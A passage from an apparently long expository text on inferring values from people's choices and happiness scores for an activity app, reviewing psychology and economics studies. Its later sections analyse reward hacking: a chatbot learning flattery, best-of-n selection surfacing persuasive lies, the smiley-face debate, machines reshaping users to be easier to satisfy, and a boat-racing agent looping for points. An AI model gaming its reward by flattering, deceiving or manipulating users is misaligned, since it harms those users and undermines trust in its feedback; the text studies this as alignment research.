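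People could report accurate weights without observing their own thinking, either by looking back over their choices and inferring what mattered or by assuming that everyone prefers a larger home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed another 421 people all the choices of one original participant and asked them to report that person's weights and method. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

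The people who chose evidently knew something that an outsider couldn't work out from their choices. They may have been directly aware of how they were deciding, or they may have had private knowledge, such as memories of past house-hunting. The researchers think private knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate.

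For reward learning, it doesn't much matter how people know their weights. But the study can't show that asking people is better than fitting a model to 100 choices, because it measured the accuracy of people's reports against that fitted model. Reported weights are probably most useful for a new user, when the app has few choices or scores to learn from.

The app would also have to check each user's reports, because accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people considered themselves. The task probably made accurate reporting easier than it would be for Maria. It listed every attribute in a table, which she doesn't have for her evenings, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing.

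Even accurate weights describe only decision utility. Maria might correctly report that comfort matters most when she picks an activity, but still feel better after an uncomfortable walk in the cold.

Some contrary results concern influences that people wouldn't think of as reasons. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that people like familiar things more but typically don't report this influence. The position of the stockings is a similar influence. Perhaps people can report the attributes they deliberately weigh, but not other things that sway them. If so, an app that always lists walks first could increase the number of walks without any user being able to say why.

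*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), a study of food choices, contradicts the findings on weights more directly. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. The study is an undergraduate thesis, and its method could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8 percent of participants. Simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring one person's weights accurately requires many choices, such as the 100 they used. With 27 choices, the attribute that seems to matter most may often be the wrong one, so the mismatch is weak evidence that people misreport their priorities.

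### Maximisers and satisficers

Some questionnaires ask people how they generally make decisions. Maximisers say they look for the best option, while satisficers say they accept the first one that is good enough. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) measured this with a 13-item scale and found that maximisers tended to be less happy, less satisfied with life and more prone to regret.

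The scale does predict some behaviour. Dar-Nimrod and colleagues (2009) found in *The Maximization Paradox* that maximisers were more willing to give up resources, such as time, for a larger set of options. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed final-year students through their job search. Students who scored high on maximising found jobs with starting salaries 20 percent higher than those of low scorers, but they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search.

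A system that learned from these students' satisfaction would advise people to take the first acceptable job, while one that learned from their salaries would advise them to keep looking. The data don't justify either recommendation, because nobody assigned the students to a strategy. Ambitious students may be more likely to call themselves maximisers, to get well-paid jobs and to expect more from any job. They may also have stricter standards for what counts as a 7. Persuading such students to search less might lower their pay without making them more satisfied.

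The link between maximising and unhappiness also depends on the questionnaire. *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?* (Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse, 2008) introduced a different scale of maximising and found no correlation with life satisfaction. The original scale includes statements about finding decisions difficult, which may partly explain why high scorers were less happy. An engineer who wants to know how thoroughly Maria searches would do better to log how many suggestions she looks at before picking one.

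### How wrong labels change the fit

Random noise in a score averages out, but random errors in the recorded action make activities look more alike, however many records the app collects. Suppose walks have a true average of 7 and television evenings 5, with equal numbers of each, and the app has the wrong label on a random 20 percent of records. The evenings filed under "walk" then average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and those filed under "television" average 5.4. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong,

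recorded gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

as long as the two activities are equally common and the errors are equally likely in both directions.

Mislabeling distorts the averages for rare activities more. If only 10 of 100 evenings are walks, the same error rate puts 8 real walks and 18 television evenings under "walk". Those 26 evenings average 5.6, while those labeled "television" average 5.1, so the gap is only about half a point. The app may then miss a good activity because few people have tried it.

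With two activities, random errors of this size shrink a difference but don't reverse it. But errors that depend on the outcome can create a difference where none exists. Suppose talking to a friend and rethinking a problem each help on 50 evenings out of 100, but users remember 20 of the successful rethinking evenings as evenings when they talked to a friend. Talking to a friend will then appear to help more often than rethinking.

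| Strategy | Successes as they happened | Successes as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a friend | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 120 (58%) |
| Rethinking the problem | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |

Talking now seems to work much better, although the two strategies are equally good. If rethinking had actually succeeded 60 times, its recorded rate would be 40 of 80, or 50 percent, and the app would still rank talking higher even though it is the worse strategy. People might make this kind of error if they believe talking helps and assume, when they feel better, that they must have talked.

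The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the recorded actions as correct.

### Getting better records

The app always knows what it suggested, so it can treat the suggestion as the action instead of relying on users to report what they did. If it picks suggestions at random, it can compare the average scores that follow each one. Suppose everyone would otherwise watch television and score 5, and a walk raises the score to 7. If half of the users who get the suggestion to walk follow it, the average score after that suggestion is 6. This 1-point gain is smaller than the 2-point effect of walking, but it is the right figure for deciding what to suggest, provided that users keep following suggestions at the same rate. If the gain were zero, it would be unclear whether walks don't help or nobody takes them.

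The app could use the phone's motion sensor to record the walks, but no log would show whether Maria rethought an argument. Parry and colleagues warn that logs can also have gaps, count background activity as use, and change the behaviour of people who know they are being tracked. Griffiths and colleagues report that when studies ask participants to find and upload their phone records, typically only 13 to 35 percent do so. Those who do may differ from the rest.

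The best available record of a mental strategy is a report made at the time. Schwarz (2007) explains that real-time reports reduce or remove memory errors, but not every other problem with self-reports. Maria may still misunderstand the question or give the answer that sounds most sensible. The app can at least ask her to record a strategy when she starts it, before she knows whether it will work, so that its success can't influence the label.

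If better records are too expensive or intrusive to collect for everyone, the engineer can collect them for a random sample of evenings and use these to correct the rest. If errors are random and 20 percent of the labels in the sample are wrong, the engineer can divide the recorded gap of 1.2 by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 2. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 checked records, the true error rate could plausibly be from 12 to 28 percent, so the corrected gap could be from 1.6 to 2.7.

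The engineer should calculate the error rate separately for good and bad outcomes. In the example of talking and rethinking, 20 of the 200 labels (10 percent) are wrong. An engineer who treated these errors as random would divide the false gap of 21 percentage points by 0.8, widening it to 26. Checking successes and failures separately would show that 20 of the 70 successes recorded for talking belong to rethinking, while all the failures are labeled correctly. Moving those 20 successes to rethinking gives both strategies their true success rate of 50 percent.

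## Checking the fitted reward against people's choices

Accurate records of what Maria did also let the engineer test the reward function. If the fitted rewards measure how good each activity is for her, and she usually picks what is good for her, the rewards should predict her choices. The engineer sets aside some evenings on which the app offered her two activities, calculates the fitted reward of each activity, and counts how often she took the one with the higher reward. The test is fair only if the engineer didn't use those evenings to fit the reward function.

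A result of 75 percent is hard to judge by itself because Maria isn't perfectly consistent. If she walks on 80 percent of dry, tense evenings and watches television on the rest, a formula that uses only weather and tension can predict at most 80 percent of those choices. The engineer can estimate this limit by offering her the same two options again in similar situations.

The pattern of the errors is often more informative than their number. Suppose the reward function predicts a walk on 50 evenings and television on another 50, and is wrong on 20 of them. If the errors are split evenly between the two predictions, Maria may just be inconsistent. If the app predicted a walk on 19 of those 20 evenings and she watched television instead, the reward function leaves out something that draws her to television.

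### Predicted happiness and hypothetical choices

Economists have run a similar check by asking people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. In one question, the options were a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours.

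The researchers asked people to predict their happiness because a choice can depend only on what people expect when they make it. A wrong forecast, a common explanation for choices that fail to make people happy, therefore can't explain a mismatch between people's choices and their predicted happiness.

On average, people's choices matched their predictions of which option would make them happier 83 percent of the time. The disagreements mostly went in one direction. In the Denver sample, 12 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the one with more money, and only 1 percent did the opposite. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than thought it would make them happier.

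Agreement also depended on what was at stake. These are the students' answers to five of the scenarios, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Decision | Chose what they thought would make them happier | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | No clear direction |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 83% | Happier at home, but chose the money (12%) |
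| More sleep or more income | 75% | Happier with sleep, but chose the income (23%) |
| Selective college or more sociable college | 75% | Happier at the sociable one, but chose the selective one (22%) |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | Happier with the passion, but chose the career (35%) |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario to test the method. They expected only enjoyment to matter there, and the answers nearly always agreed. The last two scenarios came from decisions that students had listed as important in their own lives. An app that suggests how to spend an evening probably deals with choices closer to the fruit scenario, although some evenings involve family or work.

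The researchers also had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, the other aspects alone explained 21 percent, and all twelve together explained 41 percent. In the combined regression, happiness was by far the best single predictor, with a coefficient of 0.46, but the other aspects still made a difference. The next largest coefficients were 0.12 for having a purpose, 0.08 each for the family's happiness and for control over one's life, and 0.06 for status.

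The wording of the question also changed the result. In Denver, people's answers about life satisfaction differed from their choices 11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for two questions about happiness. The web appendix to *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, shows a wider gap for the choice between sleep and income, with 7 percent for life satisfaction and 19 percent for happiness in life as a whole.

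The choices were hypothetical, and asking each person about both happiness and choice may have distorted the answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the gap between happiness and choice was about a third smaller. But a single scenario misses some people who would give up happiness if the income offered were different. Some participants chose three times between an easier life and lasting fame, with a different income attached to the easier life each time. About 12 percent gave mismatched happiness and choice answers at any one income, but 22 percent did so at least once.

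### Medical graduates and their residencies

A second study, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), used a real decision with large consequences. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a central matching system assigns them to places in a way that gives them little reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings and before they knew where they would go.

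Each student listed their top four programmes and rated them from 1 to 100 on expected happiness, life satisfaction and a "ladder" from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features, such as prestige and social life. The researchers estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' rankings and in rankings based on the three well-being measures. A weight of 1 in the table equals the average for that column.

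| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desirable for partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Future career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seems worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Prestige considerably influenced where students wanted to go but had no influence on where they expected to be happy. For the typical feature, the weight based on happiness was off by 99 percent of the weight based on choice. The error was 73 percent for life satisfaction and 63 percent for the ladder.

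Students might have been giving up happiness during a few hard years to have more later, so the researchers also asked how happy the students expected to be in their first ten years of work, the rest of their career and retirement. Combining the answers for all four periods lowered the typical error only to 87 percent, even though the researchers weighted the periods to fit the choices as closely as possible.

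The same ratings were much better at predicting which of two programmes a student ranked higher. When the ladder ratings differed, they predicted the preferred programme 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for happiness ratings. A measure can get the trade-offs badly wrong and still predict well, because one option is often better in most respects.

For example, suppose a student chooses the programme with the higher value of 2 × prestige + social life, while their expected happiness is prestige + 2 × social life. If programme A scores 6 for prestige and 5 for social life, and B scores 4 and 3, both formulas rank A higher (17 against 11 for choice, and 16 against 10 for happiness). If C scores 8 and 2, and D scores 3 and 7, the student would choose C (18 against 13) but expect to be happier in D (17 against 12).

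A high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence for a reward function if most test pairs resemble A and B. The engineer should report a separate rate for pairs like C and D, where each option is better in some way, because a machine that searches for the highest reward will often have to make such trade-offs.

### What a point of happiness is worth

Both studies covered a limited list of concerns. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, estimated the value of 126 aspects of life, from family health to trust in the courts. Participants first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as 4 more points of one aspect or 5 more points of another, with everything else unchanged.

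If M is the value of one point, a person should choose aspect j over aspect k when

Mⱼ × (change in j) > Mₖ × (change in k)

Someone who prefers 1 extra point of financial security to 5 extra points of excitement must value a point of security more than five times as much as a point of excitement. The main estimates come from 574,282 such choices by 896 people.

People valued a point of happiness or life satisfaction only about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a point of the average aspect. They valued many aspects of family well-being, financial security and health 5 to 20 times as much as the average, and parents valued their children's health 67 times as much. Social status ranked near the bottom.

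Participants in the 2012 and 2025 studies answered different questions, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the 2012 finding that happiness was the best predictor of choice. In 2012, a job that was better for someone's family could also raise the happiness they expected, so their happiness rating partly reflected their family's interests. In 2025, participants had to imagine their life satisfaction rising by a few points while their family, health and finances stayed the same. The small value they placed on that change suggests that happiness scores can't stand in for everything else, but it doesn't mean that the scores are uninformative.

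A reward function that used only happiness scores would value children's health as highly as parents do only if a 1-point improvement in a child's health raised the parent's happiness by more than 30 points out of 100, which is unrealistic.

The participants were online workers, not a representative sample, and they may have wanted to give admirable answers. In a separate survey, the researchers asked which aspects people would be embarrassed to want. These embarrassment ratings explained 15 percent of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the order mostly unchanged. It is harder to know whether people can imagine being more satisfied with life when nothing else has improved.

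### Letting a coin decide

None of these studies followed people to see whether their choices made them happy. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) did, using a website where people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a virtual coin to decide. It analysed 22,511 tosses about questions such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant keeping things as they were. The website surveyed people again after two and six months.

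People who made an important change were substantially happier afterwards than those who didn't. That comparison could be misleading, since people with better prospects may be more willing to leave a job. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails is fairer, because the coin toss didn't depend on anyone's prospects. Two months later, 56 percent of people with important decisions had followed the coin toss, so those who got heads were about 12 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails.

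The effect on the people whom the coin swayed is

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

If, hypothetically, the heads group averaged 0.2 points higher, the change would have raised happiness by 0.2 / 0.12, or about 1.7 points, for those people. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, which would be false if, for example, people felt guilty about ignoring the coin.

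For important decisions, getting heads, which meant making the change, did lead to greater happiness six months later. In the published version of the study (2021), people who got heads were also more satisfied with their decisions. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes. Someone who is torn between two options should be about equally well off with either, so greater happiness from one option suggests that they had misjudged the choice.

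The coin tossers had chosen to take part, and many dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. The results also don't cover people who were content with their job or partner, because they had no reason to toss a coin. It would be a serious mistake for an app to learn from these data to recommend quitting to everybody.

### When happiness tracks value

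The best case for inferring values from happiness scores comes from a small brain-imaging study. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021) had 33 people play a game in which they chose one of two boxes to win points, which they could exchange for money. To reach the box, they had to steer a cursor past four barriers. Hitting a barrier cost them no money, so any pleasure in avoiding the barriers came from the skill itself.

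Players rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The researchers fitted these ratings with an equation like the one for gambles, in which recent events count for more, with separate weights for money and skill. The weights averaged 0.39 for money and 0.18 for skill, but they varied a great deal between players. Some players' happiness depended almost entirely on the money, although everyone avoided the barriers about equally often.

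Brain scans gave a separate measure of value. In a region at the front of the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, activity rose after both larger wins and clean runs. Players whose happiness depended more on skill than on money also showed a relatively stronger response to skill (a correlation of 0.50). The happiness ratings therefore reflected a real difference in what people valued, without anyone asking them about it.

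This is encouraging for Maria's app, which could use ordinary mood ratings to estimate how much company or exercise matters to her. But Chew and colleagues did not check whether players with a high weight on skill would give up money for a cleaner run. Brain activity can't replace that check, because the same general region has been linked to both the value people experience and the value that guides their decisions. The weights were also not very stable, as they correlated at only 0.35 between the two halves of the experiment.

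### Three readings of a mismatch

When scores and choices disagree, the engineer has to work out why. Suppose Maria's happiness scores average 7 after walks and 5 after television, but when the app offers both, she chooses the walk only 30 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share implies that television's utility is 0.85 higher than the walk's, since σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.3. If one point of happiness is worth one unit of utility, her scores imply that the walk's utility is 2 units higher, so the two estimates differ by 2.85 units.

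| Reading | What would explain the 2.85 points | Better suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is a mistake | She wants to be happy but, when choosing, underrates walks by 2.85 points | Walk |
| Her scores are wrong | Television makes her happier by 0.85 points, but she overrates walks by 2.85 because she feels they ought to help | Television |
| She values other things | Walks make her happier by 2 points, but her mother likes to watch television with her, and that is worth 2.85 points to Maria | Television |

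All three readings predict the same scores and the same 30 percent, but they don't support the same suggestion. A combination is also possible, such as Maria underrating walks by 1 point and valuing her mother's company at 1.85.

The studies of choice give some evidence about which reading is more common. In the 2012 survey, only 7 percent of the students said that any mismatches between their choices and their predicted happiness were mistakes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Many said they were giving up some happiness for their family or a long-term goal. This supports the reading that people value things besides happiness, at least in decisions they have thought about. But people can also defend a poor choice with a respectable reason, as the experiments on swapped photographs showed.

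The coin-toss results better fit the explanation that people were making a mistake, because they were happier after a change they had been reluctant to make. But the results don't rule out the other explanations. Someone might stay in an unhappy marriage for the children's sake, which would be a sacrifice rather than an error. Or people who had just left a job might have given high scores to convince themselves they were right to go.

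### Why more choices don't settle it

If Maria faces the same choice a thousand more times, the engineer will be more certain that she picks the walk 30 percent of the time. The three readings will still fit equally well, because each predicts exactly that rate.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this result. The paper models a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Observers see only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner can produce it.

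The simplest illustration reverses both parts. In the formula

P(walk) = σ(α × [U(walk) − U(television)])

Maria picks the walk 30 percent of the time if α is 1 and television is better by 0.85, or if α is −1 and the walk is better by 0.85. The second case describes someone who prefers walks but usually acts against that preference. This is absurd, but we can't rule it out from her choices alone. Her choices also fit a person who has no preferences and acts purely from habit.

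Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation of Maria's behaviour doesn't help. Once a program can reproduce her behaviour, it takes only a few more symbols to label that behaviour as perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or indifferent. A realistic explanation has to describe her wants and her biases separately, so it may well be longer than these absurd ones.

Happiness scores add a second source of evidence, but only if the engineer assumes that a higher score usually means a better outcome. Maria's choices can't support that assumption, so the engineer has to defend it on other grounds, such as evidence on what happiness scores measure. Even then, the scores don't rule out the absurd version. They are higher for walks, as they would be if Maria preferred walks and acted against her preferences. To reject that version, the engineer must also assume that people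 usually try to get what they want.

### What extra assumptions can add

The readings can predict different choices once we make assumptions about how people go wrong. Hyperbolic discounting, one of the errors that Evans and colleagues modelled, predicts that Maria's choice will depend on how far ahead she makes it. Temptation is a plausible explanation if she plans walks for tomorrow but picks television when the evening comes, and a poor one if she prefers television however far ahead the app asks.

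The test shows that Maria's choices are inconsistent, but not which one should take priority. Engineers usually give priority to the patient plan. But someone could argue that she makes ambitious plans because she wants to seem like a person who goes for walks, and that her evening choice shows what she really wants.

The 2012 survey offers some evidence on how much of the gap between happiness and choice is due to temptation. The researchers asked people what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28 percent of cases, so people often expected to fall short of their own wishes. But other things besides happiness still mattered when the researchers used the choices people wished they would make, which means weakness of will can't explain the whole gap.

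An engineer could also assume that Maria is still learning what she enjoys. Suppose she expects a walk to be a 4 when it is really a 7, and each walk closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After n walks, her forecast is

7 − 3 × 0.8ⁿ

If television reliably scores 5 and she chooses based on her forecasts, she picks the walk 27 percent of the time at first and 73 percent after five walks, when her forecast for walking has reached 6.0. A model that accounts for this learning can give more weight to her later choices, instead of treating the early ones as evidence that she dislikes walking.

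This assumption is testable. If Maria still picks walks only 30 percent of the time after thirty of them, inexperience isn't a good explanation. But she has to go for walks to learn how much she enjoys them, and she will avoid them if her forecast is low. The app may therefore need to suggest some walks at random before her choices can test the assumption. The test also depends on her learning roughly as the model assumes. If she quickly forgets how pleasant a walk was, her choices could look like those of someone who prefers television.

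### Estimating the weight on happiness

Instead of adopting one reading, the engineer can fit a model that includes happiness and other values:

utility = a × happiness + b × other attributes

The probability that Maria chooses option i over option j is then

P(i over j) = σ(a × [hᵢ − hⱼ] + b × [xᵢ − xⱼ])

where h is expected happiness and x is another attribute, such as whether she spends the evening with her mother. If b is zero, Maria cares only about happiness. A positive b means that she would give up some happiness for her mother's company.

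To estimate a, the engineer needs choices in which only happiness varies. Maria's original choice between a solitary walk and television with her mother gives 2a − b = −0.85, which has infinitely many solutions on its own. Suppose that when her mother is away, Maria picks the walk 73 percent of the time, with the same 2-point difference in happiness. This gives 2a = 1, so a is 0.5 and b is 1.85. An evening with her mother is then worth 3.7 points of happiness to her (1.85 / 0.5).

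If Maria's mother never went away, the happier option would always be the lonelier one, and more evenings like these wouldn't separate a from b. The app could create the missing variation by suggesting a walk with her mother. Randomizing the suggestions would also help, because otherwise her mother might tend to visit when Maria is already feeling low.

Random errors in the happiness scores can still bias a, usually by making it too small. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for such errors in the 2012 study, the coefficient on happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59, while purpose, family happiness, control and status still mattered. Leaving out an attribute usually makes the coefficient too large. If Maria values exercise for its own sake and walks also make her happy, then in a model without exercise, the coefficient on happiness will also include the value she places on exercise itself.

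Maria chooses by how happy she expects to feel, but her score records how she felt afterwards. The app should therefore ask her for a forecast before some choices and use it as h in the formula. Comparing the forecasts with her later scores shows how accurately she predicts her own enjoyment. If she expects a walk to be a 4 and then rates it 7, that supports the reading that choosing television is a mistake. If she correctly expects the walk to be a 7 and still chooses television, a wrong forecast can't be the reason.

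This comparison doesn't show whether the 7 is accurate. To check, the engineer needs evidence other than her score. The app could ask about her mood during the walk and again at bedtime, without mentioning the walk. If she reports being no happier either time than after television but still gives the walk a 7, she may be rating walks as she thinks she should.

Even a perfect estimate of a only describes how much happiness counts in Maria's choices. If she gives happiness too little weight, as Levitt's results suggest people sometimes do, a reward function that uses her a would also give it too little weight.

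### Which target is right

Someone who wants the app to maximise happiness can treat every remaining mismatch as an error in people's choices. This is defensible because experiences obviously matter to people, and choices often depend on habit, advertising or a poor forecast. Some psychologists think people also give too much weight to seemingly rational reasons, such as income, and too little to how an option will feel.

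In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They might seem to write a great novel or make a friend while floating in a tank, and they wouldn't know it wasn't real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. If so, experience isn't all that matters to us.

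Defenders of happiness reply that people may refuse because the machine is unfamiliar or might break down. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking people to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. Close to half wanted to stay. This suggests that people usually refuse partly because they are attached to their present lives. But many still wanted to leave, so the reply weakens Nozick's objection but doesn't refute it. A defender can also say that people are wrong to care about reality, though an app's designer would need a strong argument before overruling its users on that point.

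Treating preferences as the target avoids overruling them. If Maria knows that walks make her happier and still prefers to sit with her mother, the app should accept that. But it is hard to decide which preferences count, since Maria's preferences may rest on false beliefs or change between morning and evening. Restricting the target to informed and settled preferences is sensible, but the engineer must then infer what she would want under conditions that may never occur.

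Choices can mislead even when a person is informed and consistent. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, the economist Douglas Bernheim and co-authors describe Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money. If the decision is hers, she feels responsible and splits the money equally. Asking her to choose between dividing it herself and letting the other person decide doesn't reveal her preference, because she would feel responsible for that choice too. A planner who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that she is best off with an equal split.

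The same problem could affect Maria's app. She might feel guilty about choosing a concert over an evening with her mother, yet be delighted if a friend had already bought the tickets. Her own choices would then be poor evidence of what she would like others to arrange for her.

Bernheim and co-authors use self-reports to describe the mental states an outcome produces, and choices to learn how people rank those states. With a single happiness score, the ranking would depend on how people answer the survey, and Maria may weigh guilt against pleasure differently when she rates an evening than when she decides what she wants. Their method avoids this problem, but it still needs accurate reports of each feeling. Because it defines outcomes by mental states, it also has trouble accounting for the preferences of people who would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine.

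Other writers doubt that either target is adequate. In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) considers a different target, the reward function that the human brain may use to learn by trial and error. This function need not match what people say they want or how happy they feel. Butlin finds some reason to think that promoting this kind of reward would help people lead good lives, but is considerably uncertain because psychologists don't yet know enough about what human reward is.

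*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values and that some values can't be placed on one scale. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. For Maria's app, the standard might resemble that of a good activity coach, who would encourage her to go out but wouldn't advise her to neglect her mother just because her scores are higher when her mother isn't there. The app could then respect duties that the scores don't record. But someone would still have to do the hard work of negotiating the standards, and people may disagree about what a good coach would do.

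The choice of target has little effect when someone is deciding between an apple and an orange, because happiness and preference nearly always agree. When the choice was between a passion and a practical career, happiness and preference differed for 38 percent of the students. For a decision like that, the app would do better to show Maria how happy similar people were with each option and let her decide how much their happiness should count.

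## Using the score as a training target

A survey records biased answers without acting on them, so the damage stops at a misleading average. A system that trains on the answers repeats whatever raised them, including things that raised them by mistake. We can write a user's score after an action as

score = wellbeing + reporting bias

where wellbeing is how good the outcome really was for the user, in whichever sense the engineer has chosen. Reporting bias is everything else that moves the answer, such as politeness, gratitude or a false belief about what the advice will achieve. A bias that is the same for every action cancels out when the system compares actions, and a random bias averages out. Training goes wrong when some actions cause more bias than others, because the system can then raise the score by choosing those actions.

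Suppose Maria's app has grown into a chatbot, and she asks it about a quarrel at work.

| Reply | Effect on wellbeing | Effect on reporting bias | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Flattery | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Training uses only the last column, so the chatbot learns to flatter. Collecting more ratings would only make the 0.8 more precise. Flattery would keep its lead, unlike an option that comes top by chance, which tends to fall back when new ratings arrive.

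Even a very rare error can become common among the replies a system sends if it selects them for their scores. Suppose the effects of a chatbot's ordinary replies on wellbeing and on reporting bias vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. One reply in 1,000 is a persuasive lie that adds 3 points to the score and takes 1 point from wellbeing. In a survey of typical replies, the lies would raise the average score by only 0.003. The next table shows what happens if the system drafts several replies and sends the one that would get the highest score.

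| Number of drafts | Average gain in score | Average gain in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.40 | −0.38 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

With 10 drafts, nearly half of the gain in the score is real. With 10,000, the drafts almost certainly include a lie, and the system sends it. So an engineer who sees scores and wellbeing rise together when testing a weak system can't assume they will keep doing so under stronger optimisation.

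### An early dispute about training on happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2001) proposed training powerful machines to make people happy. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward. Hibbard also wanted these machines to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions as rewards.

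He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. On a smaller scale, the average score in Maria's app would similarly rise if its unhappiest users found it useless and deleted it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In a message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard added that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a very accurate recognizer of human expressions.

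Yudkowsky argued in the essay *Magical Categories* that the training examples don't determine what should count as a smile. Suppose the positive examples are photographs of smiling people and the negative ones are frowns, cats and boats. Both "a happy person's smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all these examples. A machine might understand the difference between the two rules perfectly and still have a reward that follows the second.

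Yudkowsky's other argument would hold even if the machine classified every smile correctly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it could get more smiles by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard was right that a very capable machine could recognise a smiley, but this doesn't show that its reward function would exclude smileys. The argument about classification matters less for happiness scores, because Maria decides what number to enter. It matters again when a fitted reward function predicts her score for a kind of reply that no user has rated. The argument about growing power applies directly, because until a chatbot can manipulate Maria, it has to help her in order to get a high score.

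By 2012 Hibbard had changed the target to people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded a different mistake, which was that a machine would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot. A chatbot that raises scores by lowering users' expectations is a mild version of this problem.

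### When a system can learn from corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat the problem mathematically. Each situation s has a true reward R(s), but the system observes

observed reward = Cₛ(R(s))

where Cₛ is a corruption function that can differ from one situation to another. Their examples include a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, while losing every race.

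One measure of failure is regret, defined here as the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. If any true reward and any corruption of the observed reward are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with its opposite. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Maria's walks score 0.7 and her television evenings 0.4. These scores could be accurate, or she could be using the scale upside down, in which case the true values are 0.3 and 0.6. The app receives the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it chooses, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. There is no way to determine from the scores alone which world the app is in, just as there is no way to rule out from Maria's choices alone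 that she always acts against her own preferences.

Maria is very unlikely to be using the scale upside down, so Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q situations have corrupted rewards. This limit may not help, because even a system that knows some rewards are false and tries to maximise the true ones can end up with nearly the highest possible regret. The system learns a situation's reward only by being in that situation, so it has no other evidence that could show the reward is falsely high.

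The remedy is to let the system learn about a situation from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. The system can then learn the true reward of every situation if each one meets either of two conditions:

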